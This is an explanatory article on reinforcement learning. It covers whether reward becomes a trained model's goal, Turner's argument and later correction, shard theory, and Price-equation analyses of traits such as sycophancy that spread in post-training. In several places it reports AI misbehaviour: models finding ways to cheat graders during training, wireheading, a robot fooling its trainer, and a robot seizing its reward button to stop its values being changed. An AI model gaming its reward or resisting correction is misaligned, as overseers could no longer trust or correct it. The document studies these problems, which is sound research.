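# Reward as a reinforcement signal, and whether learned values stay bound to context

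## Reward, policies and the two predictions about what training produces

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, some process gives the result a numerical score, called the reward, and a learning algorithm uses the reward to adjust the program so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play chess, Go and poker, and AI companies use it to turn text-predicting networks into assistants.

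The mathematics of the method describes how scores change during training, but not what the finished program will pursue in situations that training never covered. The reward itself might become the program's goal. Training might instead produce many separate values, each active only in circumstances like those that formed it, and these might stay separate or merge into one consistent set of preferences. Anyone who predicts how an AI system will act in a new situation has to take some view on this, even if only implicitly.

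### How a reward changes a policy

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. For a chess program, the situation is the position on the board and the actions are the legal moves. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers.

Most tasks take more than one step, so designers usually look at the return, the sum of the rewards over a whole attempt. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox describes an agent that has to cross a grid to a goal square and receives a reward of −1 for every move. Six moves give a return of −6 and ten moves give −10, so a higher return means a quicker trip. Designers often also discount later rewards, which means counting them for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward that arrives two steps later counts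 for 0.81 of its full value.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the weights in the direction that raises the expected return. An early and very simple one is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. For a task with one action per attempt, the update in today's usual notation is:

Δθ = α (r − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

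- θ stands for the weights, and Δθ for the change that the algorithm makes to them after one attempt.
- α is the step size, a small positive number.
- r is the reward for this attempt.
- b is the baseline, often a running average of recent rewards. It may not depend on the action just taken.
- π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to action a in situation s.
- ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the weights so as to raise the (logarithm of the) probability of that action most steeply.

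The last factor identifies the action the policy took, and the reward sets how far the weights move toward repeating that action. If the reward is below the baseline, the bracket is negative and the weights move away from repeating it.

In Williams's smallest case, the policy has a single adjustable number p, the probability of choosing option 1 over option 0. With a convenient choice of step size and a baseline of zero, p changes by α times the reward times (y − p) after each choice, where y is the option chosen. Let p be 0.2 and α be 0.1. If the policy chooses option 1 and receives a reward of 1, p rises by 0.08 to 0.28. If it chooses option 1 and receives nothing, p stays at 0.2. Suppose only option 1 is rewarded, and it always earns a reward of 1. The policy initially chooses option 1 a fifth of the time, so p rises at first by an average of 0.016 per choice, and it keeps rising until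 the policy chooses option 1 almost always.

Williams proved more generally that the average update never points away from higher expected reward. If all weights share one step size, the average update equals that step size times the gradient of expected reward. The theorem is about averages, so a single lucky attempt can still strengthen a bad action. It also assumes that situations come from one fixed source, and it does not cover behaviour in situations from elsewhere.

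When an attempt has many steps and the reward comes only at the end, the algorithm adds up the directions for all the actions and multiplies the sum by that reward. This is a crude form of credit assignment, the step that determines which earlier computations or actions a reward strengthens or weakens. A blunder in a game the program won is reinforced by the same reward as the winning move. The blunder becomes less likely only over many games, because the program loses more often when it makes that move.

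REINFORCE is a model-free method, which means it doesn't use predictions of how the world will respond to an action. A model-based method uses such predictions to compare possible courses of action before choosing one. For example, an animal might learn the way to the largest portion of food in a maze whose four ends hold 4, 0, 2 and 3 units. An experimenter then cuts the 4 units to 1 and places the animal beside them so that it discovers the change. A model-based learner can work out that the best route now leads to the 3 units, whereas a model-free learner has to walk the old route again, perhaps several times, before its habits change. However, "model-free" describes the training algorithm, and a network trained this way may still do something like planning internally if that helped it score well.

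### From text prediction to reinforcement

Game-playing programs can start from random weights, but developers pretrain language models on text before reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) describes the pretraining objective as maximizing the sum of the log-probabilities that the model gives to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in existing documents. The result is a network that continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model, the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. A model of the same size that had also gone through the later stages of training answers in two sentences and gives the dates of Bush's terms.

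Developers call those later stages post-training. Lambert divides them into instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example answers; preference tuning; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, says the three teach form, taste and judgment, respectively. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) explains that when preference tuning uses reinforcement learning, the reward comes from a second neural network trained on pairs of answers that people have compared. With verifiable rewards, it comes from a fixed rule that compares the model's answer with a reference answer.

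The vocabulary of policies applies directly to language models. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) treat the prompt plus everything written so far as the situation and the next token as the action. A checker scores only the complete answer, so a single score may apply to thousands of actions. Their objective also includes a penalty that grows as the model's answers diverge from those of the starting model.

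That starting point matters a lot. Clay and colleagues tried to train models to produce a particular film quotation, rewarding only answers that contained it. A model that already produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, after about 40 training steps without visible progress. A smaller model that began at about 0.5% never learned. An action that the policy never takes earns no reward, so the update has nothing to strengthen. This limit applies to all-or-nothing rewards. When the researchers gave partial credit for near misses, reinforcement could build up behaviour that the original model almost never showed. The task was deliberately artificial, but the mechanism is the one in Williams's formula, and it means that pretraining supplies much of the behaviour that reward then acts on.

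### What the word "goal" can refer to

In discussions of these systems, "goal" can mean what the algorithm increases, what the designers want, or what the trained policy pursues. Switching between these meanings causes much confusion.

The algorithm increases the expected return, less any penalty terms, which may not be what the designers want. Knox imagines a self-driving car whose reward is +1 for each stretch of progress and −1 for a crash. A drive that covers four stretches and then ends in a collision has a return of 3, while leaving the car parked has a return of 0. Everyone involved would prefer the parked car, but the algorithm will push toward the crash. Knox and coauthors examined nine published reward functions for autonomous driving in this way, and seven gave a higher return to a drive that crashed halfway than to a car that never moved.

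Suppose the designers repair the reward and the car learns to arrive safely. What the policy pursues, meaning what its choices steer toward even when circumstances change, is still uncertain. It might be the address the passenger gave, the sort of place where training trips usually ended, or whatever makes the score go up. As long as these coincide, they produce the same driving, so the training record cannot show which one the policy pursues. The AI laboratory DeepMind has drawn a similar division, which Analytics India Magazine reports as one between the designers' wishes, the blueprint they actually build from, and the system's behaviour. The last part differs from what the policy pursues, because several different pursuits can produce the same behaviour.

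Decision theory defines exactly what it means to pursue things consistently. A utility function is a single scale on which an agent ranks all outcomes. An expected-utility maximizer picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. In another of Knox's examples, safe arrival is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. Setting out with a 90% chance of arrival and a 10% chance of a crash is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. This is more than 0, so a maximizer with these utilities drives. Someone who would rather stay parked than take that risk must have a different utility function. If the other two values stay the same, a crash must be worth less than −90.

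A utility function thus fixes, across all contexts, how much of one thing the agent will give up for another. A maximizer that accepts the one-in-ten risk on a motorway will also accept it in a car park, unless the outcomes differ in value. The return in reinforcement learning has the same form, a number for each way things might go, and Knox calls it a utility. But the return is part of the training process, and the trained network may or may not contain anything comparable.

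The whole debate also involves a distinction between wanting something terminally, for its own sake, and wanting it instrumentally, as a means to something else. A chess player normally wants the opponent's queen instrumentally, because capturing it helps to win. If designers reward a program for captures, they may end up with one that takes pieces and loses games. A policy could seek reward as an end or because a high score serves some other purpose.

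### Many values or one set of preferences

The first prediction, which the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope put forward in 2022, is that training should produce many context-bound values. These are learned influences on decisions, each active only in situations like those that formed it. Turner and Pope call them shards, and they call their wider account shard theory. They based the prediction on the view that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and does not automatically become the agent's goal.

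The rival prediction, consolidation, is that a system that can act well across unfamiliar situations will have merged its context-bound values into preferences that hold, with the same weights, in every situation. If consolidation were complete, the system would be close to an expected-utility maximizer.

To see the practical difference, suppose a company trains an assistant on customer-service chats, where graders reward reassurance, and on software testing, where graders reward blunt reports of faults. A hospital then asks the assistant to tell patients about a defect in their heart monitors.

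If the assistant's values are context-bound, its answer depends on which part of training the request resembles. It may be reassuring when the request reads like a support chat, and blunt when the same facts are presented like a fault report. Predicting its behaviour then requires knowing its training history and having some idea of which cues trigger which value. Good test results are evidence mainly about situations that resemble the tests.

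If the values have consolidated, the assistant weighs comfort against candour the same way in every context. An evaluator could measure this weighting in the support chats and use it to predict what the assistant will tell the patients. Rewording the request without changing the facts should make little difference. The drawback is that a bad weighting would affect every job the assistant did.

Real systems may fall between the two. A model might apply one scale to everything that looks like programming and another to everything that looks like conversation. We can't infer from either prediction alone whether reward becomes the goal. A fully consolidated agent could rank outcomes by the reward they bring or by something unrelated. A policy with context-bound values could include one that favours reward but is active only when the situation looks like a graded test.

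## A robot rewarded for picking up trash: why reward need not become the goal

Suppose a person trains a cleaning robot by pressing a button whenever it puts a piece of trash in the bin. Each press delivers a reward, and the learning algorithm makes the robot's recent behaviour more likely. The robot becomes a good cleaner and also learns that the rewards come from the button. Will it now try to press the button itself?

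*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) uses the example of a robot rewarded for picking up trash to argue that reward probably won't become the robot's goal. Many researchers expected that it would, and a standard textbook introduces reinforcement learning as learning how to maximize a numerical reward. Turner, who had written a doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning theory, had expected it too.

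The essay's term for the expected danger is "reward optimizer", meaning an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task done to the task done without reward. Given a choice between a dirty room with a working reward button and a clean room with a disconnected one, such a robot chooses the dirty room. The definition is only about choices, so an agent could meet it without explicitly representing reward. Sweeping trash under the rug to fool its trainer isn't enough to make a robot a reward optimizer, because its goal may be to hide the trash.

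### What a reward strengthens

Turner illustrates the mechanism with the example of a person who goes out for pizza after work. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to eating the pizza: it will be fun to see friends, the shop is nearby, this slice is mine and I'm hungry. None of these thoughts is about reward. They become more likely in similar situations, and the person becomes someone who goes out for pizza with friends.

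Another person might have been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be. Credit assignment would strengthen that thought too, and with enough repetition they might start acting for the sake of reward. Turner accepts that this can happen, but sees nothing in credit assignment that produces the thought in the first place.

While the robot cleans, its network is presumably running computations about trash, bins and arm movements, and the reward strengthens those computations. Once the robot understands its reward button, it can predict that pressing the button would make it press more often. It would have a reason to press only if it already wanted such changes to itself. Turner suggests reading "reward" as "cognition-updater" to avoid the word's pleasant associations.

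Williams's update formula supports most of this, because the reward only scales the update and need not be among the policy's inputs. But the essay originally overstated the case by saying that reward reinforces earlier computations. In November 2022 Turner revised this to say that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. The gradient update can include any change to the weights that would have made the action more probable, even one that builds a computation the network wasn't yet performing. Turner still expects learning to build most easily on existing concepts. For example, someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can quickly learn to run from large furry animals.

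### Reward as a statement of what is good

Turner's other main claim is that it is usually better to treat reward as a reinforcement schedule, chosen for the behaviour it builds, than as a measure of how good an outcome is. Designers often treat it as the latter. Turner's claim could be true even if every trained agent ended up chasing reward.

Reward shaping, the practice of adding small rewards for intermediate steps, shows how rewards differ from utilities. To speed up learning, the trainer might give the robot a tenth of a reward for turning toward a piece of trash, without believing that turning toward trash is a tenth as good as binning it. A utility function also ranks outcomes that never happen, whereas a reward for an action the policy never takes doesn't change the weights.

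The forum version of the essay concludes that reward is "not an optimization target at all". Turner later weakened this to the claim that reward doesn't automatically describe the trained system's values. The weaker claim is easier to defend because some programs do optimize for reward. Designers can choose rewards that match how good the outcomes are, as Knox does with self-driving cars, and a program that searches directly for high-reward outcomes then uses those rewards as utilities.

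### Four supporting arguments

Some reinforcement learning algorithms, such as value iteration, provably converge to the policy with the highest return. Value iteration keeps a table with an estimated value for each situation, and repeatedly replaces each entry with the highest available sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next situation. Large rewards therefore raise the values of the situations that lead to them. If a drug that gives 100 units of reward is 20 steps away and the discount factor is 0.9, it adds about 12 units to the value of the starting point. Unless something else is worth more, the agent heads for the drug.

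Turner points out that the way people learn doesn't force them to travel the world for cocaine. Theorems about learning from experience generally assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every situation. A robot that did this would soon destroy itself, so the theorems don't apply to real robots.

Reward might still become the goal, even though this argument shows that it isn't guaranteed to. Value iteration calculates from a complete model of the world without exploring, and a planner with a good enough model can likewise predict the effects of a drug it has never taken. A language model in training can also explore with far less risk than a robot, because a terrible answer doesn't break it. The AI company Reflection generated more than 100 million attempts while post-training Beam, a model with about 500 billion weights. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes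 how staff kept revising the grading rules during the run as the model found new ways to cheat.

Another reason to expect reward optimizers is that training selects for high reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for everything that coincides with reward. If an agent receives reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. An agent that wants the reward itself has no advantage in this training.

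The reply depends on the word "exactly", since real graders make mistakes. Suppose a camera replaces the robot's trainer and counts trash as gone whenever it is out of sight, and the bin is jammed in one room out of twenty. A robot that wants trash in the bin earns reward in 95% of rooms. A robot that wants trash out of sight earns reward in every room, because it can hide trash under the rug when the bin is jammed, so training favours it. But this robot still wants trash out of sight, not reward. A robot that wants reward would do equally well, so the camera's mistake gives no reason to expect one of these two goals over the other.

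Varied training could make a network more likely to adopt reward as its goal. If training includes both mazes and sonnets, thinking about reward can help with both, while thinking about rhyme helps only with sonnets. Turner mentions this possibility in the essay and replies that training selects equally hard for agents that simply do the various rewarded activities. Both kinds of agent do score equally well, but that doesn't settle which kind a network learns more easily.

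Turner's third argument is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, roughly success in passing on one's genes, including through relatives. But it produced people who care about food, friends and children, and who use contraception. It is therefore invalid to infer that "we selected for X, so we got an agent that optimizes X".

This works as a counterexample, and one is enough to refute a claim of logical necessity, but it is much weaker as evidence about how likely reward optimizers are. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not favour thoughts about it, whereas a language model has been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

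The last argument concerns wireheading, in which an agent triggers its own reward directly, like someone with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre. A robot that already wants trash put away can predict that pressing its reward button repeatedly would make it want button presses instead. It would then leave the trash on the floor, so it doesn't press the button. Turner expects agents with most other goals to reason in the same way, and thinks this is why people usually don't wirehead, since someone who cares about their dog, for example, doesn't want to stop caring about it.

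This requires the robot to acquire its other values first and to understand what pressing the button would do to it. A robot that bumps into the button while exploring on its first day meets neither condition, and credit assignment would make it press again. Turner proposes keeping the button away from the robot until it can foresee the effects. This is sensible, but it makes the argument depend on what the trainers do. Pope added that the robot might still seize the button to prevent anyone from changing its values. It would then be seeking power instead of reward, which would still be a problem for the trainer.

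### Systems that plan

The most persistent objections concern systems that look ahead. In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, a later refinement of REINFORCE that developers have used to train language models. Critics doubted that the essay, limited this way, still covers the cases that matter, and some doubted that its claim holds even for these methods.

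The essayist gwern gave AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, as an example of a system that optimizes reward. AlphaZero combines a neural network that estimates who is winning with a tree search that explores possible continuations. Its reward depends only on winning, not on the margin, and programs of this type are known for giving up territory or pieces when they are ahead if that makes the win safer. With more search, the network's errors matter less because more branches reach the end of the game and its actual result. In gwern's view, the network is a cache that saves computation.

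Turner replied that the search relies mostly on the network's estimates, which reflect past rewards, so the whole system may pursue something that was correlated with reward in training. If the system's ability came mostly from searching directly on the reward signal, Turner would agree with gwern. They therefore disagree partly about how much of a system's ability comes from search while it is running.

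The disagreement is also partly about the word "reward". AlphaZero plans toward the result its reward function measures, and in that sense gwern is right. But the game it searches contains no button or computer, so no line of play leads to a high score without a win, and AlphaZero never faces the choice between them that defines a reward optimizer.

Reward is the goal for AIXI, a mathematical idealization of an agent that weighs all computable hypotheses about its surroundings and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Turner agrees that AIXI would kill people and wirehead forever, unless the reward were something like a constant. But AIXI maximizes reward by definition, not as a result of training, and Turner knows of no real training process that approaches it as a limit.

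Gwern also challenges the essay within its own limits, because a model-free algorithm can produce a policy that does something like planning. In a choice between two levers, where only the left one gives a reward, a simple network that receives no input learns to pull left. If the experimenter then swaps the levers and stops the training, the network keeps pulling left forever. Suppose the experimenter trains a network with memory in the same way, but swaps the levers often and lets the network see the rewards it has received. After training ends and its weights are fixed, this network still responds to a swap by pulling the wrong lever a few times and then switching to the other.

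Good statistical reasoning would produce the same delay. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the odds of a recent swap start at about 1 to 100. Each failure multiplies those odds by four, because failure is four times as likely if a swap has happened. After three failures in a row the odds are about 0.64 to 1, and after four they are about 2.6 to 1, which makes it worth changing levers.

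The second network is a counterexample to the idea that model-free training yields only fixed habits, because it keeps following the reward when the reward moves. It learned to do so because the designers gave it past rewards as input and using them earned it more reward in training. It has no task apart from getting reward, so we can't tell what it would do if its task and its reward diverged.

### People, and the people who build the systems

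People plan too, at least for important decisions. One critic, who had done research on dopamine, argued that humans choose by estimating future reward and that smarter planners estimate it more accurately. But people also die for causes, and many say they would refuse to enter the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give them a simulated life of maximal reward. The critic's explanation was that people optimize reward badly, because the thought of abandoned relatives is so vivid that it outweighs everything they would get from the machine.

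The explanation conflates two ways of choosing. Someone may reject the machine because the thought of abandoning their family feels terrible now, or because they predict less reward over the rest of their life. Only the second is planning for reward, and the prediction would be wrong if the machine works as described. If any vivid thought counts as a reward estimate, the theory fits every choice a person could make. Another participant added that highly rational people often adopt goals, such as a cause, and put them ahead of their own needs.

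Human behaviour doesn't entirely support Turner's argument, however. In a footnote to the essay, Turner guesses that most people, unless very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than eat pizza without enjoying it. A reward optimizer would make the same choice, if pleasure is reward. Turner doubts that pleasure and reward are the same, and expects people and AI systems to care about reward somewhat, but not primarily.

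A 2023 reply argued that reward is the optimization target of capabilities researchers, the people who try to make AI systems more powerful. Its author agreed that a policy trained with current methods doesn't necessarily act to maximize reward. But these researchers want systems that earn high reward across many tasks, and they discard methods that don't produce them. The author therefore expected policies trained with Dreamer, a reinforcement learning method built for strong general performance, to look more like reward maximizers than policies trained only to be studied.

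This is a fair warning against treating today's algorithms as permanent, but it doesn't show that the better methods will produce reward optimizers in Turner's sense. Developers want a high score because it normally means the task was done well. They would have no use for a program that skipped the task and edited the score.

The same ambiguity came up when Turner disagreed with a talk by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. By Turner's account, the talk presented reinforcement learning as producing reward maximizers. A commenter suggested that Bengio meant the training process, which searches for high-reward policies, while Turner meant the policies themselves. Turner thought Bengio was talking about how trained policies behave in new situations, but found the later clarifications hard to reconcile with the slides.

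### The correction about pretraining

Turner's most important correction concerns timing. The 2022 argument assumed that reward could become an agent's main goal only if the agent thought about reward early in training. A new agent wouldn't, because it doesn't know what reward is. People likewise come to value friends and hobbies long before they hear that the brain has a reward system. Turner asks why a new agent would think "putting trash away will lead to reward" any more than "putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue".

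A language model can think about reward from the start of reinforcement learning because pretraining has already taught it about reward, grading and AI systems that chase high scores. Almost every training task also has a grader, while very few have an incidental feature such as a blue wall. In 2022, Turner noted that pretraining might change the analysis but did not work out how. In 2025, Turner withdrew the argument and accepted that reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

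Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely than in 2022, for two further reasons. Models may have learned from their training text that clever AIs pursue reward, and may do the same once they classify themselves as clever AIs. Models have also turned out to be easier to steer than Turner expected, including toward reward if someone wanted that. Turner still forecasts that ordinary training won't spontaneously turn a system into a reward optimizer, and still holds that the definition of reward doesn't make it the goal and that realistic reward functions don't represent goals.

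With this correction, the question is how training changes the share of a model's attempts that involve thinking about the grader. That depends on how common such thinking is at the start and how much extra reward it brings.

### The Price equation for a trait under training

In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats. In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average of any trait changes under selection. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) showed in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that the same equation holds for a model in training.

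Their derivation treats prompts paired with answers as the population. It uses four quantities:

- Pr<sub>t</sub>(x, a) is the probability of prompt x with answer a at training step t.
- s<sub>t</sub>(x, a) is the trait score, the amount of some property in that pair. It might be 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't.
- T<sub>t</sub> is the trait level, the average of s<sub>t</sub> over all pairs, weighted by their probabilities.
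- ω<sub>t</sub>(x, a) is the factor by which the training step multiplies the probability of the pair, Pr<sub>t+1</sub> / Pr<sub>t</sub>.

Probabilities sum to 1 before and after the step, so the average of ω under the old probabilities is 1. (This assumes that no pair goes from impossible to possible.) To average something under the new probabilities, we can multiply it by ω and average under the old ones. With E for an average under the old probabilities, the change in the trait level is:

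ΔT = E[ω s<sub>t+1</sub>] − E[s<sub>t</sub>]

Write s<sub>t+1</sub> as s<sub>t</sub> + Δs and separate the terms:

ΔT = (E[ω s<sub>t</sub>] − E[s<sub>t</sub>]) + E[ω Δs]

Since E[ω] = 1, the bracket equals E[ω s<sub>t</sub>] − E[ω] E[s<sub>t</sub>], which is the definition of a covariance. The result is the Price equation:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s<sub>t</sub>) + E[ω Δs]

The covariance, or selection term, is positive if the answers that training makes more probable tend to have more of the trait. The other term, transmission, measures changes in the score of the same answer. It is zero for traits visible in the text, because a flattering answer is flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It can matter for traits inside the network, since training may change how the network represents something.

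For example, suppose 20% of answers flatter the user, and a training step multiplies the probability of each flattering answer by 1.2 and of every other answer by 0.95. The average factor is 0.2 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 1, so the probabilities still sum to 1. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.04, so the share of flattering answers rises from 20% to 24%. This can happen even if the reward function has no term for flattery, as long as flattering answers were better than average in some way that earned reward. If no answers flatter, the covariance is zero and the share stays at zero.

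Soubki and colleagues call this indirect amplification or suppression trait hitchhiking. They first tested it in a small simulated policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Each answer's chance of reward depended on a hidden quality, and the trait was correlated with that quality but had no effect on reward. Over 2,000 updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, which illustrates Turner's point about red objects numerically.

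### Following a stranger's hint

The same researchers then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint, such as "Another person suggested D," except in a control condition with no hints. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. In different runs, the hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers per question. The researchers repeated each condition three times.

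The researchers measured the hints' effect on 512 further questions, giving each question two different wrong hints. They compared how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint named it and when the hint named another wrong answer. By the end of training, models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. The effect was close to zero for models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, and for models trained without hints.

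The dividing line makes sense because the questions have four options. A hint that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a guess, but one that is right half the time is worth copying if the sum is hard. So "hitchhiking" is a slightly misleading word here, because copying a good hint is itself a way to earn reward, whereas the foxes' ears did nothing to make them tame. The result is still awkward for developers, since a correct reward function trained models to defer to whoever had spoken last.

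Following the wrong hints doesn't show whether the models wanted reward. A model that had only learned to follow suggestions would do this, and so would a model that wanted reward, couldn't do the arithmetic and expected hints to be right.

Soubki and colleagues used the Price equation to calculate changes that differed from the measured ones by less than 0.033 in every condition. In another experiment, they tracked 15 internal features of a larger model as it trained on math word problems. They adjusted only the layers after the point of measurement, which made the transmission term zero. The calculated and measured changes correlated at 0.98.

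These figures are less impressive than they look because the equation is true by definition, and calculating ω requires the model from both before and after the update. Good agreement does show that a limited sample of answers, about 2,000 per update in the hint experiment, can give accurate estimates, which is useful for tracing where a change came from. The researchers point out that the equation explains past changes and doesn't forecast the rest of a training run.

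### Forecasts for the Beam model

A forecast requires an assumption about how reward turns into ω. Reflection took one from population genetics while training Beam. Its background is the replicator equation, which *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) describes as the standard model of how frequencies change under selection. In this equation, a type's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff.

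Reflection's training method has the model attempt each task several times and scores each attempt relative to the others in the group. Let a behaviour appear in a fraction π of attempts, and let its reward exceed that of the alternatives by g, measured in standard deviations within the group. The relative scores average zero, so attempts with the behaviour score (1 − π)g on average and the others score −πg. Each type pushes the policy toward itself in proportion to how common it is and how well it scores. The push toward the behaviour is therefore proportional to π(1 − π)g, and the push toward the alternatives is the same size with a minus sign. The difference between them drives L, the logarithm of the behaviour's odds:

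dL/dt ≈ 2κη g π(1 − π)

Here κη is a single constant that sets the speed of learning. Behaviours with positive g become more common, those with negative g become rarer, and those with g near zero stay about as common. In the ordinary replicator equation, a constant payoff advantage changes the log-odds at a constant rate. In this equation, the factor π(1 − π) makes the log-odds of rare behaviours change more slowly. The factor is 0.25 for a behaviour that occurs in half of all attempts and about 0.01 for one that occurs in 1% of them, so with the same advantage the rare behaviour's log-odds change about 25 times more slowly.

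Reflection fitted the constant on one completed run and applied a version of the equation to 318 post-training runs. This version predicts that reward itself rises in proportion to the spread of rewards within a group. Its predicted gains had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, so they explained about 62% of the variation (the correlation squared). Predictions based only on the pass@k ceiling, a limit based on how often at least one of several attempts succeeds, had a correlation of 0.46 and explained about 21%.

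The forecasts of unwanted behaviour were a separate test, and the company gives no comparable figure for them. Staff used the equation and measurements from before reinforcement learning began to predict whether a misbehaviour would spread or shrink under different reward functions. They then used these forecasts to design filters and reward changes against faults such as unnecessary formatting and templated answers. Unlike the Price equation, these predictions could have failed, but a correlation of 0.79 leaves a good deal unexplained, and an advantage measured at the start may change as the model improves.

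On Turner's question, the equation supports both the original argument and the correction. If wanting a clean floor and wanting reward lead to equally good scores, g is zero and training leaves the two in roughly the proportions set by pretraining and the early examples. If thinking about the grader leads to even slightly higher scores, it becomes more common, slowly at first if it is rare.

The trait level in these equations is an average over all prompts, so a model that flatters every customer and no programmer can have the same level as one that flatters everybody half the time. To tell them apart, we need to know which situations trigger the behaviour.

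## A child who learns to reach for juice: shard theory and context-bound values

Shard theory is an attempt to explain why rewards would tie a behaviour to some situations and not others. Pope and Turner proposed it in September 2022 as a theory of human values. They started with people because human upbringing was the only process they knew of that reliably produces agents who care about things in the world and, often, about each other. They hoped the same principles would hold for artificial networks.

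Shard theory assumes that the fine wiring of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, starts out mostly random, so a newborn has to learn even simple concepts. The brain learns them by constantly predicting what it will sense next and adjusting when it is wrong. It also learns by reinforcement, with rewards delivered by circuits that the genes build.

### From a reflex to a value

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby with a pouch of apple juice. They suppose that the baby's genes build a circuit that delivers a reward when the baby is hungry and its tongue detects sugar. The circuit can't respond to juice as such, because a newborn brain has no concept of juice for the circuit to connect to.

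One day the baby happens to grab a pouch within reach and takes a sip. The circuit delivers a reward, and credit assignment strengthens what her brain was doing just before. After enough sips, she has learned a simple rule, which is to move an arm toward a pouch if it is in the middle of her visual field. This is a reflex, so if someone puts the pouch behind her, she does nothing.

Some months later she has a rough model of the room, including things she can't see. While her model places the juice behind her, she happens to turn around and sees the pouch, and her old reflex makes her reach for it and drink. The reward now also strengthens turning around when juice is behind her. In the same way, rewards strengthen a basic kind of planning, in which she predicts that a movement will bring the pouch into view and moves for that reason.

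Pope and Turner call all the learned influences that steer her toward juice a juice shard. They define a value broadly, as a contextual influence on decisions, so even the original reflex might count. It is more useful to treat the difference between the reflex and her later behavior as one of degree. The reflex ties a single movement to a single sight. The older child turns, crawls or tugs at a parent's sleeve depending on where she thinks the juice is. These movements have nothing in common except that they lead to juice, so it becomes natural to say that she values it.

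The shard remains bound to context, but "context" here means whatever signals reach its circuits from the rest of the brain. A child lying in the dark can activate her juice shard by thinking about breakfast. If nothing brings juice to mind, the shard has no influence on what she does.

Credit assignment doesn't have to be precise for this to work. Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, suggests that the brain might use a crude rule that strengthens every computation from the last 30 seconds that differs from what was running just before. This would also strengthen any twitch in that time. But twitches rarely come before the next reward, whereas reaching for the pouch often does, so only the reaching keeps gaining strength. Many other things also reliably accompany reward, such as the straw or the adult who brings the drink. Udell therefore expects a learner to end up with many values, one for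 each such thing it can recognize, rather than a single value for whatever the reward was meant to encourage.

### How several shards settle one decision

Suppose there is juice to the child's left and a friendly adult to her right. If she keeps turning back and forth, she gets neither, so learning should make her less likely to dither and more likely to carry out one plan. Pope and Turner describe the process that produces the plan as bidding. The child considers a plan and predicts its results, and each active shard makes her more or less likely to carry it out. The juice shard makes her more likely to carry out plans that she predicts will lead to drinking juice.

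Pope and Turner think that shards draw on one shared model of the world and that most are optimizers only in the sense that a thermostat is. They did not intend "bidding" to suggest a committee of little people. Udell thinks the larger shards of an adult are more capable than this and treats them as negotiators. In Udell's example, a student who dislikes her own egotistical streak turns down the top law school that accepted her, because she expects life there to reinforce it. Her other values block the plan before the streak becomes too strong for them to resist.

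Udell also thinks that if shards negotiated perfectly, the person's behaviour would resemble maximizing one blended utility function. Shard theory is therefore compatible with consolidation as an end point, and the dispute is about how far real learners get toward it.

Biologists have described something like bidding in the lamprey, a parasitic fish. Separate brain regions for tracking prey, fleeing predators and building nests send signals to a structure called the striatum, and the strength of each signal depends on the circumstances. The striatum lets the region with the strongest signal control the muscles. This makes bidding biologically plausible, but only one region takes control in the lamprey, while Pope and Turner's account requires plans that combine several interests. The lamprey research also doesn't show that rewards create the bidders. Shard theory doesn't specify how large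 the bids are or how the brain combines them.

### Why learned values start out bound to context

A policy with three weights is enough to show how context-binding arises. Suppose the child sometimes meets a juice pouch in the kitchen (context A) and sometimes in the garden (context B). Her policy uses three features, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent: a pouch is in view, she is in the kitchen, she is in the garden. The two contexts are then:

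x<sub>A</sub> = (1, 1, 0)

x<sub>B</sub> = (1, 0, 1)

Her preference for reaching is w · x, the sum of the weights on the features that are present. Let this be the logarithm of the odds that she reaches, so a preference of zero means a 50% chance. If she reaches in the kitchen and gets a reward, Williams's update adds the same amount, η, to the weight of every feature that was present:

Δw = η x<sub>A</sub> = (η, η, 0)

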